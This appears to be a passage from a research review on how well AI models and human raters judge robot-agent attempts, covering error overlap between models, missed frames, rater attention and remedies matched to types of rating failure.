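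Cases where a model caught something that people had missed are harder to find. In *ManiTaskGen* (2025), people and a model disagreed about 22.7% of the attempts that three agents made at household-style tasks. The researchers rechecked these cases and judged the model wrong in 47.1% of them, or about 11% of all attempts, and considered the rest ambiguous. They report no cases in which the model was right and the people were wrong, but the people who rechecked may have missed the same things as the first judges.

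*Spotlight* (2025) compared the errors that people and models marked in generated videos, though the videos didn't show agents choosing actions. People marked about 600 errors in videos from the generator they found worst, while one model marked about 1,800 in videos from that generator. Some of the extra errors could be real flaws that people missed, and others could be false alarms. A benchmark that treats human labels as the truth can't separate the two, because any flaw that a model finds and people overlooked is scored as the model's mistake. Collision records from a simulator or force sensor readings would be a fairer standard.

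*FailBench* measured how much the models' errors overlap. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of attempts both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The average was 0.28, and for the two best models it was 0.27. If two models each got a quarter of the attempts wrong independently, their overlap would be only about 0.14, so the best models share more errors than chance would produce. The researchers nevertheless took the overlap they found as a sign that the models judge attempts differently. A majority vote of the top three scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone.

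*FailBench* tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but none of the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may do better. A more capable model could still fail if it received too little of the recording. Navasardyan and colleagues supplied 32 still frames to models that couldn't take video, so a brief contact could fall between two frames. *PlaylistEval*, in which models judged answers about very long videos, examined 100 mistakes by the best models. In about 76% of them, the model never received the decisive moment, while in about 6% it misread a frame it had received.

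The question raters are asked also matters. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) adapted the experiment with the basketball passes and found that models focused on a task left out hazards they could otherwise report. A model asked only whether the robot put the cup on the shelf may not mention the broken glass beside it.

For now, models may be more useful for directing a rater's attention. Navasardyan and colleagues had a model first find the part of the picture that would show the outcome, then judge a close-up of that part. This raised its score from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 answers but made 160 correct ones wrong. The same close-ups could help human raters, although the researchers didn't test that.

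Written comments from a model are riskier, because a rater who reads that the gripper slipped might "see" a slip that never happened. *RoboGaze* (2026) uses models to describe errors in generated robot clips and then check the descriptions. The check removed more than half of the claims that the video didn't support, but it also rejected more real errors. Unsupported claims about physics were still the most common problem.

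### Matching the remedy to the failure

If a robot knocks over a bottle and the rater's choice doesn't reflect it, the cause could be any of the four failures in the table.

| What went wrong | What could help | Evidence from people judging agents |
|---|---|---|
| The clip didn't show the bottle clearly | Another camera view, depth cues or sensor readings | OpenAI says the white lines addressed the fake grasps, but gives no figures |
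| The rater was looking elsewhere | Marked key moments, close-ups or a second viewing | FARPLS made labels more consistent, but its effect on misses is unknown |
| The rater looked at the bottle but didn't notice it fall | A direct question, such as whether anything fell over | Naming one feature improved the rewards learned from the coffee clips |
| The rater noticed but gave it the wrong weight | Separate criteria, different wording or training | Training and wording changed people's choices in the delivery game |

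The evidence for the second row comes partly from people watching generated videos, who looked more at errors on a second viewing. The third row has the weakest support because the software in the coffee experiment also changed how it interpreted the answers.

It makes sense to address these failures in the order of the table. Asking raters whether anything fell over won't help if the bottle is out of the frame, and raters can't apply training on penalizing collisions to the ones they don't notice. Adding camera views also has limits, since raters have to divide their attention among them.
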